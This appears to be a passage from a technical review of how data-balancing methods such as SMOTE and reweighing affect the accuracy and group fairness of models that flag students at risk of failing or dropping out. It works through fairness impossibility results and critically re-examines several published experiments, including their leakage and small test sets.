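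SMOTE can cause a subtler form of the same leakage if it runs before the data is split. It can create a training record by interpolating between a student who ends up in the training set and one who ends up in the test set, so the model trains on a partial copy of a student it is supposed to predict. Removing Tomek links from the whole dataset can also inflate a model's scores without copying any records, because deleting students near the border between classes removes some of the hardest cases from the test set.

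According to Intharah and colleagues, Vandewiele and colleagues examined more than 20 studies in 2021 that had reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth. The scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling.

The mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers from a random sample of studies that applied balancing methods in many fields. In 46 of them, the researchers balanced the whole dataset before splitting it, and in another 23 they did not report the order. After adjusting for the number of papers published in each period, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications contain this error, plus or minus about 11 percentage points.

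Balancing the test data makes a model look more precise than it is, even when the data contains no copies. Among 1,000 students, of whom 10% are at risk, a model with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% flags 60 who are at risk and 135 who are not, so its precision is 31%. In a test set with 500 students of each kind, the same model flags 300 who are at risk and 75 who are not, so its precision appears to be 80%. A college that relied on the second figure would expect four in five of its tutoring places to go to students who needed them, but fewer than one in three would.

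The remedy is to split the data first and balance only the training part. In cross-validation, where each portion of the data serves once as the test set, the developer has to balance the training data again in every round. The data used to choose the threshold and check the correction should also keep its natural mix of outcomes and include no students from the final test.

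## When fairness must cost accuracy and when it need not

The model in the tutoring example has a recall of 60% and a precision of 50% in both groups, but its false alarm rate is 6.7% in A and 25.7% in B. As long as failure is more common in B, no model can close that gap while keeping recall and precision equal across the groups, unless it makes no false alarms. Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether closing a gap makes a model less accurate, partly because they measure accuracy against different things.

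### Why the measures conflict

The main results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that the ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were true, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction.

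Take a group of N students with base rate p. The model flags recall × p × N students who are at risk. For each of them it also flags (1 − precision)/precision students who are not, which is one if precision is 50% and three if it is 25%. Dividing the number of needless flags by the (1 − p) × N students who are not at risk gives the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall

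The false alarm rate is 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for A and 3/7 × 1 × 0.6, or 25.7%, for B. When precision and recall are equal, the ratio of the false alarm rates must equal the ratio of the base-rate odds, here 3.9. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives an odds ratio of 1.6. The tool also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap in false alarm rates further.

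A school can choose which two measures to keep equal, but the third then differs.

| Kept equal | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (50%) and recall (60%) | False alarm rate | 6.7% | 25.7% |
| Recall (60%) and false alarm rate (15%) | Precision | 31% | 63% |
| Precision (50%) and false alarm rate (6.7%) | Recall | 60% | 16% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for scores that are calibrated within each group. They also ask that at-risk students have the same average score in both groups, and that students who are not at risk do too. If scores are calibrated, those in each group add up to its number of at-risk students, 100 in A and 300 in B. Let y be the average score of at-risk students and x the average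 score of the others:

A: 100y + 900x = 100, so x = (1/9)(1 − y)

B: 300y + 700x = 300, so x = (3/7)(1 − y)

Unless the groups have equal base rates, both lines can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example, calibrated scores would be 50% for flagged students in both groups. For the rest, they would be 4.5% in A and 18.8% in B. At-risk students would then have fairly close average scores, 32% in A and 38% in B, but students who are doing fine would average 8% in A and 27% in B.

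The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies even to scores based on a tutor's hunches. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. A college where two groups fail at 19% and 21% can therefore come close to meeting all three conditions.

Flagging equal shares of both groups also conflicts with equal error rates. With a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% in both groups, the model flags 19.5% of A and 28.5% of B. The shares could match only if recall equalled the false alarm rate, which would make the flags no better than random. With three or more outcomes, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* finds that both conditions can hold, but only under very specific circumstances.

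### Why balancing does not help

Reweighing removes the conflict only in the training data, where it gives both groups a base rate of 20%. Suppose a model has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% in both groups. On the reweighted records, its precision is also the same in both groups, at 50%. On the real students, recall and the false alarm rate don't change, because reweighing gives one weight to all at-risk students in a group and another to all the others in that group. But precision is now 31% in A and 63% in B, as in the middle row of the table. About two in three flags in A would be needless, compared with about one in three in B.

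The equation applies to a school's actual students, and training weights do not change how many of them fail. Balancing can shift the difference from one measure to another, and a developer who checks fairness on balanced test data won't see which measure it has shifted to.

### What the price is depends on the measure

None of this yet says that reducing a gap lowers accuracy. Suppose a finer model divides B's 1,000 students into three bands.

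| Group B | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Middle band | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| The rest | 120 | 520 | 19% |

Until now the school has flagged the high and middle bands. To reduce false alarms in B, it can flag only the high band there and leave its flags in A unchanged.

| | High and middle bands | High band only |
|---|---|---|
| B's false alarm rate | 25.7% | 8.6% |
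| B's recall | 60% | 40% |
| B's accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| B's balanced accuracy | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Gap with A in false alarm rate | 19 points | 2 points |
| Gap with A in share flagged | 24 points | 6 points |
| Gap with A in recall | 0 | 20 points |
| Gap with A in precision | 0 | 17 points |

The change raises accuracy but lowers balanced accuracy by 1.4 points and leaves 60 more at-risk students without help. A paper that reported accuracy and the false alarm gap could present this as an improvement in both fairness and accuracy, while one that reported recall could present it as a serious loss for B, though both would be describing the same 180 students in the middle band.

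Leaving out the middle band avoids 120 needless flags but misses 60 students. This is worthwhile if a miss is less than twice as bad as a needless flag. That is more likely to be true when flags lead to rejection than when they lead to tutoring.

### Why a constraint cannot beat the best rule

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) makes the general argument that fairness constraints can make a decision rule perform worse. Suppose a rule earns one point for each at-risk student it flags and loses c points for every flag. Flagging a student whose true risk is p then adds p − c points on average. The best rule flags everyone whose risk is above c and nobody below it, with the same cut-off for both groups. Any requirement that changes who is flagged either adds a student with p below c or removes one with p above it, and each change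 lowers the expected score by the difference between p and c. A requirement that doesn't change who is flagged leaves the score the same, and no requirement can raise it.

In the example, a school with c = 0.25 should flag the middle band, because dropping it loses the equivalent of 180 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 15 at-risk students reached. Plain accuracy corresponds to c = 0.5, at which the middle band should not be flagged. The rise in accuracy from 70% to 76% therefore doesn't contradict the argument. The school's original cut-off was wrong for maximizing accuracy, and reducing the false alarm gap happened to correct it.

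The trade-off also depends on the kind of equality required. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare rules that would each detain 30% of them. They estimated that, relative to the rule that was best for public safety, violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9% with equal detention rates for Black and white defendants, by 7% with equal false alarm rates, and by 4% with equal detention rates only among people with similar numbers of past convictions. For each type of equality, the best rule used a separate threshold for each group.

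Fairness can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose 20% of students fail in each of two groups. The model cannot distinguish between students in the first group, so it gives them all a 20% risk. In the second group, it gives half the students a 0% risk and half a 40% risk. A cut-off of 25% flags half the second group and nobody in the first, so the first group gets no tutoring, even though all the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that someone could produce this pattern deliberately by ignoring information about the group they wanted to favour, so using a single threshold does not prove that the treatment is fair.

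### Real models are not the best possible

The argument applies to the best rule that the data allow, which no school has. A model trained on 200 students may fit chance patterns in their records, and a fairness constraint could reduce this. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), note an earlier suggestion by Berk and colleagues that such a constraint can work as a regularizer, which keeps a model simple enough to do well on new cases. The constrained model could then be both fairer and more accurate on next year's students.

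A model can be made fairer without losing accuracy, but a model trained with a fairness constraint, like one trained on balanced data, should be compared with a well-tuned alternative. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that Islam and colleagues made models fairer with no loss of performance by choosing better training settings. It also reports that Cruz and Hardt found no method of altering the data or the training that achieved a better trade-off than applying separate thresholds for each group to the best available models. This weakens the case for rebalancing as a fairness method, since thresholds are also much easier to inspect and undo.

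### Recorded outcomes may be wrong

A more radical reply is that the records themselves are unfair. If teachers mark one group's coursework too harshly, some of that group's recorded fails should have been passes. A model that corrects the teachers' mistakes will then look less accurate against those records than one that repeats them.

Wick and colleagues tested whether fairness must reduce accuracy using simulated data, so they knew the true labels. They made the true labels independent of group, corrupted some of them to disadvantage one group, and trained models on the corrupted version. Models with more equal shares of positive predictions between groups were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

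The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Wick and colleagues' *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also used COMPAS data, treating the recorded reoffending as true and then corrupting those labels. When true rates differed between groups, enforcing equality reduced accuracy even against the true labels, and improved it only once enough labels had been corrupted. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. The reviewer also criticized the paper's method for relying on extra unlabelled data that its users must assume to be fair.

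What the school is trying to predict matters here. Two groups may well have equal ability but fail at different rates because one has more students with jobs or weaker earlier schooling. Those failures would be real, and the students would need help. Equal ability is therefore a much better reason for equal admission rates than for equal shares of tutoring places.

The effect of pushing a model towards equal predicted rates across groups also depends on the kind of error in the records. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyses two kinds mathematically. Under label bias, records show the wrong outcome for some students, with a probability that depends only on their group and true outcome. If the groups' true rates are equal, pushing for equal predicted rates then moves the model towards the fair one. Under selection bias, the recorded outcomes are correct but some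 students are missing, and pushing for equal predicted rates overcorrects.

Suppose that in groups A and B, a quarter of students have a 50% risk of failing and the rest have a 10% risk, so 20% of each group fails. If half of B's passing students are missing from the records, perhaps because they transferred to another college, B's recorded failure rate rises to 33%. A perfectly fair model, which gives every student their true risk, would then have an average score of 22.5% on B's remaining students and 20% on A's, because high-risk students now make up a larger share of B's records than of A's. Forcing the averages to match would push B's scores below the students' true risk. In Wick and colleagues' simulations, methods that enforced equality on a skewed training set overcompensated and became unfair to the other group.

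According to Favier and colleagues, reweighing amounts to assuming a particular form of selection bias. It is the right correction if base rates differ because records went missing in that way. If they differ because teachers mismarked the work, or because more of B's students really do fail, reweighing corrects for selection bias that didn't occur. Even under selection bias, reweighing did less well in their experiment than the theory led them to expect. They could only guess that the random forest they used responds weakly to weights.

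A school usually cannot tell these situations apart from its records alone. Favier and colleagues show that many combinations of a fair world and a biased process can produce the same data, and each implies different thresholds. Outside evidence would be more useful, such as marks from other teachers who grade a sample of work without knowing whose it is.

Defrance and colleagues tested this trade-off using real school records for 856 students, for whom Lenders and Calders had collected both actual results and other people's guesses at those results. They trained models on the guesses, which they took to be more biased, and applied methods meant to reduce differences by sex and parents' education. Improving fairness reduced accuracy when they evaluated the models against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy rose together when they used the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off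 on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

This is good evidence that changing what accuracy is measured against can reverse the conclusion. It is weaker evidence about ordinary early-warning systems, because they are trained on actual results, which were the trusted standard here. The finding applies most directly to models trained on human judgments, such as teachers' predicted grades or past admissions decisions. The sample is also small, and the results are averages over only five random splits.

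### When one group is harder to predict

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, start from the opposite assumption, that the recorded outcomes are correct but the inputs are less informative for one group. Their numerical example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, students with the bad outcome average 0 and those with the good outcome average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the scores for the two outcomes overlap more.

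Suppose a college admits on this score and half the applicants in each group would succeed. The most accurate cut-off for the advantaged group is 2, which wrongly rejects 2.3% of those who would succeed. For the disadvantaged group it is 2.5, which wrongly rejects 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes both rates 2.3%. This meets Dutta and colleagues' definition of equal opportunity, which treats success as the positive outcome. (If "flagged" is the positive outcome, the same condition is called equal false alarm rates.) But the college then admits 15.9% of the disadvantaged applicants who would fail, up from 6.7%, and its overall error rate for that group rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

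Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions on which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, suppose the disadvantaged applicants who would fail averaged 0, as in the other group. A cut-off of 2 would then be both fair and optimal, although in reality the 15.9% will still fail when they arrive. The imagined distribution is a reasonable description of what an undistorted exam might look like, but it proves little about a particular college, because such distributions exist whatever the facts are and, as Dutta and colleagues say themselves, are not unique.

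A more practical result from the same paper is that collecting another piece of information about a group makes its outcomes easier to tell apart if and only if that information improves prediction beyond what the existing inputs provide. For example, a second attendance figure calculated from the same register would add nothing. In the exam example, a second, independent score on which the two kinds of disadvantaged applicant differ by 1 point would reduce the error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%. Matching the advantaged group's 2.3% would require a difference of about 2.6 points, which would make the second test nearly as informative as the first.

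In the banded example, suppose an early assignment splits B's middle band into two halves, one with 55 at-risk students and 35 others, and the other with 5 and 85. Flagging the high band and the riskier half gives a recall of 58%, almost as high as before, while the false alarm rate falls from 25.7% to 13.6% and accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. Better data can reduce both a gap and the number of errors, which no constraint can do for a model that is already the best possible. The equation still holds, though, and precision is now 65% in B and 50% in A.

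Such data may also be impossible to get. Some students fail because of things that happen after the prediction. Others may object to a college monitoring them more closely because they belong to a group whose outcomes its model predicts poorly. Dutta and colleagues answer that an institution can collect the extra information from everybody, and that applicants often welcome the chance to give it. Their answer seems reasonable for interviews but less so for wifi logs.

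### A fixed number of places

Most schools can flag only a limited number of students. If a school has 480 tutoring places, dropping B's middle band frees 180 of them. Giving these places to A's unflagged students, of whom 4.5% are at risk, would reach about 8 students who need help instead of 60, so this way of reducing false alarms does much more harm than it appears to.

Suppose the school has only 300 places. With the number fixed, precision, overall recall and accuracy rise and fall together, because each place given to a student who is not at risk is one that an at-risk student doesn't get. The three measures therefore agree on which model is more accurate, and the remaining issue is who gets the places.

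| How the school fills 300 places | At-risk students reached in A (of 100) | At-risk students reached in B (of 300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Equal recall | 44 | 131 | 175 |
| Equal share of each group | 61 | 100 | 161 |

Equal recall requires moving about 33 places from students in A with a 50% risk to students in B with a 33% risk. The average loss is the number of places moved multiplied by the difference in risk, which is one sixth here, so between five and six fewer at-risk students get places. Equal shares reduce the total further because they take places from students in B's high band and give some of them to students in A with hardly any risk. They also leave a larger gap in recall than the ranked list did.

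Small differences in risk may explain why Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy in practice. One of their four projects was for El Salvador's Ministry of Education, which wanted to identify the 10,000 students most likely to drop out among about 300,000 in San Salvador. The disparity in the models' recall between students who were old for their grade and the rest was as high as 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall on one year's students, then applied those thresholds to a later year's students. In all four projects, precision changed by less than one percentage point.

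The El Salvador estimate rests on only a few yearly comparisons, so it does not rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The school system could also help only about 3% of its students. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this matters because many at-risk students near the top of a list fall just above or just below the cut-off, and swapping some for others loses little accuracy. In their project on mental health outreach to people released from jail, the result held at every list size they tried. Further down a list, they expect swaps to lose more. In the example, finding ten more at-risk students takes 30 places in B's middle band but 53 among the rest. Rodolfa and colleagues also expect a larger loss where the model predicts one group much less well than another, since the school must then work through more students in that group to find each one who needs help.

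## Experiments that balance student records and compare groups

Rodolfa and colleagues narrowed gaps by adjusting thresholds, without changing the training data. Other researchers have balanced the data and compared predictions across groups, and two of these experiments had opposite results for fairness. Sha and colleagues found in 2022 that balancing usually made predictions fairer and could also make them more accurate, while Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that it made predictions more accurate but less fair. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two teams designed their experiments, and the second result may be largely due to copies of the same students appearing in both the training and test data.

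### Eleven techniques on three tasks

Sha and colleagues used three datasets. The first held 3,703 forum posts by students at Monash University, which a model had to sort into posts about course content and other posts. The second covered 180,785 enrolments in 39 courses on the online platform XuetangX, and 82% of those enrolments ended in dropout. The third held 24,806 OULAD records, about half of them passes. For each task they rebuilt a model that had done well in earlier work, using neural networks for the posts and the dropouts and a random forest for OULAD.

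The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, applied 11 balancing techniques to the rest, and measured AUC and the ABROCA between men and women. Besides SMOTE, ADASYN and Tomek links, they tried several methods that delete selected records. Edited nearest neighbours removes records whose class differs from that of the records around them, condensed nearest neighbour removes records far from the border between classes, and NearMiss selects records by their average distance to the rarer class. One-sided selection applies Tomek links and then condensed nearest neighbour. The "pipeline" applies the four best-performing techniques in sequence.

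| Technique | Posts, AUC | Posts, ABROCA | Dropout, AUC | Dropout, ABROCA | OULAD, AUC | OULAD, ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.842 | 0.068 | 0.882 | 0.042 | 0.799 | 0.041 |
| NearMiss | 0.835 | 0.074 | 0.880 | 0.028 | 0.794 | 0.023 |
| Edited nearest neighbours | 0.831 | 0.084 | 0.877 | 0.019 | 0.785 | 0.043 |
| Condensed nearest neighbour | 0.824 | 0.075 | 0.882 | 0.032 | 0.794 | 0.029 |
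| Tomek links | 0.831 | 0.060 | 0.879 | 0.026 | 0.799 | 0.024 |
| SMOTE | 0.833 | 0.069 | 0.890 | 0.028 | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| SMOTE within clusters | 0.843 | 0.058 | 0.887 | 0.049 | 0.798 | 0.050 |
| SMOTE near the border | 0.834 | 0.080 | 0.885 | 0.034 | 0.798 | 0.036 |
| ADASYN | 0.844 | 0.055 | 0.883 | 0.048 | 0.797 | 0.030 |
| SMOTE, then Tomek links | 0.840 | 0.064 | 0.887 | 0.026 | 0.795 | 0.029 |
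| One-sided selection | 0.822 | 0.074 | 0.881 | 0.042 | 0.798 | 0.018 |
| Pipeline | 0.839 | 0.081 | 0.886 | 0.032 | 0.802 | 0.049 |

In percentages, AUC moved by between −2.2% and +0.9%, and ABROCA by between −55% and +23%. That makes the effect on fairness look enormous, but the starting values were small. ABROCA is the average difference in recall between the two groups across all false alarm rates. The biggest improvement, in the dropout task, therefore reduced an average difference of 4.2 points to 1.9, and the biggest deterioration, in the forum posts, raised one of 6.8 points to 8.4. (For OULAD the model predicted passing, but ABROCA comes out the same either way, because swapping the outcomes only reflects both curves.)

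In Sha and colleagues' results, only Tomek links and the combination of SMOTE with Tomek links lowered ABROCA, and so improved fairness, in all three tasks. They report this correctly when they go through the results, but early in the paper they say that three techniques did so, including SMOTE alone. SMOTE in fact raised ABROCA on the forum posts from 0.068 to 0.069. The difference is trivial, but it shows how small a change can decide whether a technique counts as working when the only test is whether a number went up or down.

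By that test, ABROCA fell in 21 of the 33 combinations of technique and task and rose in 12. The ranking of techniques changed from task to task. Edited nearest neighbours gave the best ABROCA on dropout and the worst on forum posts. SMOTE within clusters was among the best on forum posts and the worst on both other tasks. A college that chose its technique from the results on one task could easily have made ABROCA worse on another dataset.

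Fewer cases support the claim that fairness and accuracy can improve together. Both measures improved in seven of the 33 combinations, four of them in the dropout task. An eighth is unclear because the table lists a rise of 0.05% in AUC beside a value that has fallen. In the only OULAD case, SMOTE raised AUC by 0.001 and lowered ABROCA by 0.001. Sha and colleagues looked at AUC separately for men and women and found that oversampling tended to raise it for whichever gender started with the lower AUC, without consistently lowering it for the other. This counts against the idea that one group must lose whatever the other gains.

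Each column has a single baseline, so if that baseline's ABROCA were high by chance, most of the techniques below it would look good. Sha and colleagues give no margins of error, whereas *Accuracy Is Not Enough* checks every ABROCA value against 200 random reshufflings of the group labels to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

### Did they balance outcomes or genders?

The paper's title and much of its introduction are about class balancing, but the stated aim of the method was parity between gender groups in the training set. The figures confirm that the balancing was by gender. In the dropout data, men made up 69% of enrolments before balancing and about half afterwards. Men account for 71% of those who dropped out and 60% of those who didn't, so giving the two outcomes equal weight would have left the data about 65% male. In OULAD, half the students passed, so outcomes were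 already nearly balanced.

This experiment balances groups with tools made for balancing classes. SMOTE therefore has to generate extra women or extra men. If it places a new student between a woman who passed and a woman who failed, someone must decide whether the new student passed, and Sha and colleagues do not explain how they decided. If the generated students' outcomes are partly arbitrary, the training data contain errors mostly in the records of one gender.

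It also makes the OULAD results harder to explain. The records were already 55% male, so balancing the genders would take weights of only 0.92 for men and 1.10 for women. A change that small should barely alter a random forest trained on almost 20,000 records. Yet ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.050 across the techniques, even though Sha and colleagues report that they all produced a similar gender mix. The mix therefore can't explain the differences in ABROCA. They may be due to which records each technique deleted or created, to chance, or to both.

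### Hardness bias

Sha and colleagues offer another explanation, that outcomes are harder to predict for one gender than for the other. They measure difficulty with a score called k-disagreeing neighbours. For each student, they find the five most similar students (k = 5) and calculate the share who had the opposite outcome. A failing student with four passing students among the nearest five scores 0.8, and a model that relies on similarity will probably get that student wrong.

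Hardness bias is the difference between the distributions of this score for men and for women. They measure it with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions P and Q are identical:

distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over all possible scores. As a simplified example, suppose every student is either easy (a score of 0) or hard (a score of 1), and 20% of men and 30% of women are hard. The distance is then about 0.08. The three original datasets had distances of 0.021 to 0.034, which in this example would correspond to a gap of about three or four percentage points between men and women.

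Hardness bias and ABROCA moved in the same direction for 10 of the 11 techniques on OULAD, and for eight of 11 on both the forum posts and the dropout task. In the dropout task, nearly every technique lowered both measures, so agreement was likely even if the two were unrelated. The pattern is suggestive, and Sha and colleagues claim only an association.

However, a low hardness bias after balancing can be misleading. Deleting hard-to-classify records, or surrounding them with synthetic ones of the same kind, makes the training data look easier without making next year's students any easier to predict. On the forum posts, ADASYN removed 95% of the hardness bias but only 19% of the ABROCA. Hardness bias is probably more useful before balancing, as a sign that one group's records explain its outcomes poorly. Dutta and colleagues' result about collecting better information implies that adding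 more copies of those records won't fix this.

### Copying students by race

Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler method on a much smaller group, the 215 Indiana students taking Advanced Placement statistics. They duplicated randomly chosen records of students who were neither White nor Asian until there were as many as for White and Asian students. Then, at each of three prediction dates, they compared four types of model trained on the balanced data with the same four types trained on the original data.

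The original models performed poorly. After the first review assignment, their recall averaged 0.32, their accuracy 65% and their balanced accuracy 0.57. These figures match a test set of 54 students, 18 of them at risk, in which each model identified about six of the 18. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 36 of the 54 students, or 67%, slightly above the models' average accuracy.

Copying raised accuracy, balanced accuracy, recall and precision at all three dates, but it also widened the demographic parity gap each time. All of these changes were statistically significant. The equal opportunity, average odds and predictive parity gaps did not change significantly. When Cheng and colleagues did the same for the 33 students eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, performance again rose and some gaps widened. They conclude that uneven group sizes are not the only source of bias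 and that balancing alone may not remove it.

The effect sizes in the paper show that each significance test compared four models with four other models. A small p-value therefore means that the results were consistent across the four algorithms, but it doesn't indicate whether they would hold for other students. If all four algorithms were evaluated on the same unrepresentative test set, it could skew their results in the same way.

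Chance could also have affected the results considerably, because only about six of the 54 test students belonged to the smaller racial group. If a third of those six were at risk, as in the test set overall, the group had two at-risk students, and its recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A different prediction for one of them could then change the equal opportunity gap by up to 50 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues treat 20 points as the largest acceptable gap.

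### Were the copies in the test set?

Cheng and colleagues write that they balanced the dataset by race before preparing it for training. Elsewhere they say that the last step of preparation was to split the transformed data into 75% for training and 25% for testing. Together, these passages indicate that they copied records before the split, which is the form of leakage that Intharah and colleagues found to be common.

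The effect would be large because the group has so few students. Matching the 190 White and Asian students would mean copying the records of 25 people until there were 190, or between seven and eight records each. The test set would contain a quarter of the 380 records, or 95, and about 48 of those would belong to the copied group. Almost all of the 48 would have copies in the training data. A model that memorized them and stayed at 65% accuracy on everyone else would score about 83% overall.

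The size of the gain supports this reading. The test statistics for the first-assignment models imply that average accuracy rose by at least 16 points. If the researchers had copied records only in the training set, the test set would still have held about six students from the smaller group. Going from all six wrong to all six right would have raised accuracy by only 11 points. The rest would have to come from better predictions for White and Asian students, whose records were not copied.

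Chance differences in which students landed in the test set could account for some of these results. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues use models for the same 215 students to compare men with women. The genders were already equal in number, so the researchers copied no records. After the first assignment, these models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.57 in the race analysis. The published figures are again consistent with a test set of 54 students, 18 of them at risk. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the two test sets contained different students. If so, drawing a new set of 54 students can change accuracy as much as anything the researchers did to the data.

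Leakage would also help to explain the wider demographic parity gap. In the tutoring example, 10% of group A and 30% of group B are at risk. A model that caught a fifth of the at-risk students in each group and flagged nobody else would flag 2% of A and 6% of B, a gap of 4 points. A perfect model would flag 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 points. As a model improves, the shares it flags approach the real base rates, so the gap widens if those rates differ. Cheng and colleagues went from models that missed two thirds of at-risk students to models that scored much better on their test set. If the racial groups had different rates of exam failure, the parity gap would have grown for this reason alone, whether the improvement was real or came from memorized copies.

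### Adjusting thresholds and removing race

Cheng and colleagues then kept the balanced data and used a tool from the software package Fairlearn to set a separate threshold for each group to meet a chosen fairness condition. The demographic parity gap shrank significantly at all three dates. The equal opportunity gap shrank significantly only for models that used background information alone, and it was about 0.10 after the first assignment. Accuracy and precision fell slightly at the first two dates. The predictive parity gap rose at all three dates, but never significantly. Such a rise would be expected under Chouldechova's equation if the groups' base rates differed.

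The gender analysis used the same tool without copying any student records. With data from two assignments, the adjustment reduced the average number of missed students from 9 of 18 to about 3, and the number of false alarms from 5 of 36 to about 3. Changing a single threshold can't reduce both errors, because flagging more students never removes a false alarm, but separate thresholds can if one group's goes down while the other's goes up. Still, an increase in accuracy from 74% to 88% is large for two thresholds, and choosing them on the test students could also produce it. The paper doesn't specify which students the tool was trained on.

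Removing race from the inputs did not significantly change any performance measure at any date. The only significant change among the 12 fairness comparisons was a fall in the predictive parity gap when the models had only background information. The equal opportunity gap rose slightly at every date. Cheng and colleagues point out that other variables can carry the same information as race. The Fairlearn tool also requires each student's group to apply the right threshold, so a college that used it would still be using race after removing it from the inputs.

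Results for the other two traits were less clear. Removing gender noticeably lowered performance and widened the gaps until the researchers adjusted the thresholds. Removing lunch status slightly lowered performance and increased bias. With 54 test students, I would not expect these patterns to repeat reliably, and Cheng and colleagues say the dataset is too small to support practical use elsewhere.

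### Balancing groups and outcomes together

In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to predict which of 264 pupils at two North American middle schools would do badly on a test taken after a game about a tug-of-war. The network based its predictions on the pupils' moves in the game. Its recall was 47% for girls and 30% for boys, and 43% at one school and 27% at the other. Unequal group sizes can't explain these gaps, because girls and boys were almost equal in number, as were pupils from the two schools. Balancing the groups would therefore have changed the data very little.

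Cock and colleagues balanced combinations of traits and outcomes so that, for example, struggling boys at one school counted as much as successful girls at the other. Balancing gender, school and outcome together reduced the recall gap between genders from 17 points to 8 and the gap between schools from 16 to 5. Balancing only school and outcome brought recall to 59% at both schools but left a gender gap of 14 points. AUC did not change significantly. They rebalanced only the training data in each of ten rounds of cross-validation, which kept copied records out of the test data.

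The 59% recall is far higher than either school's initial recall. Because AUC barely changed, much of the rise probably came from flagging more pupils, as expected from the odds calculation. Using a different threshold for each school might have worked as well.

Cock and colleagues also selected their results in a way that favors oversampling. They tried five versions of it and reported the one with the smallest average gaps in missed students. When gaps vary by chance, the smallest of five will tend to be smaller than the gap the same version would produce on new students. Chance variation was large, particularly in their second dataset of 191 undergraduates taking linear algebra. Each round tested about 19 students, of whom about eight had failed, including perhaps three women. The original model missed 56% of failing women on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across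 rounds.

They also tried balancing without demographic data. They grouped students by behaviour, for instance separating those who experimented systematically in the game from those who relied on trial and error, and then copied the records of students with the rarer patterns. They report that this also reduced bias. The method could suit a school that doesn't have data on race or income, or isn't allowed to use it, though this result was also selected from five variants.

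A larger and more recent test balanced only outcomes. Endahti, Hariguna and Saputra (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SMOTE-Based Data Balancing on Decision Bias*, used data on 3,630 students, 39% of whom had dropped out. They split the data before applying SMOTE to the training part, then tested a boosted-tree model on the remaining 726 students.

| | Original data | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9720 | 0.9721 |
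| Dropouts missed (of 284) | 26 | 27 |
| Graduates flagged (of 442) | 24 | 29 |
| Demographic parity gap, men and women | 23.1 points | 22.2 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Average odds gap | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

SMOTE appears to have had almost no effect here. The ranking of students did not change, which fits the earlier results for strong algorithms. Because dropping out was already common, SMOTE should raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.6, and the number of students flagged rose from 282 to 286. Endahti and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off of a little accuracy for a little fairness, but the difference in accuracy was not significant, and they did not test the differences in fairness. If the 284 dropouts were split about evenly between men and women, one student would change a group's recall by 0.7 points, as much as the improvement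 in the equal opportunity gap.

The task was also easier than a college's would be, because Endahti and colleagues left out 794 students who were still enrolled, whose outcomes are the least clear. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* uses the same dataset but keeps all three outcomes, and oversamples to correct the imbalance in both outcomes and groups. After oversampling, the demographic parity gap between men and women was still 17 to 19 points for dropping out, and 21 points on a measure that covers all three outcomes.

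*Bias aware machine learning for student dropout prediction* (2025) reports that SMOTE substantially improved the accuracy of a boosted-tree model, XGBoost, and narrowed the gaps between subgroups. The clearest gains were in identifying displaced students who would drop out. These results contrast sharply with those of Endahti and colleagues, who also used SMOTE with XGBoost. A shift in the effective threshold might explain the gains in accuracy.

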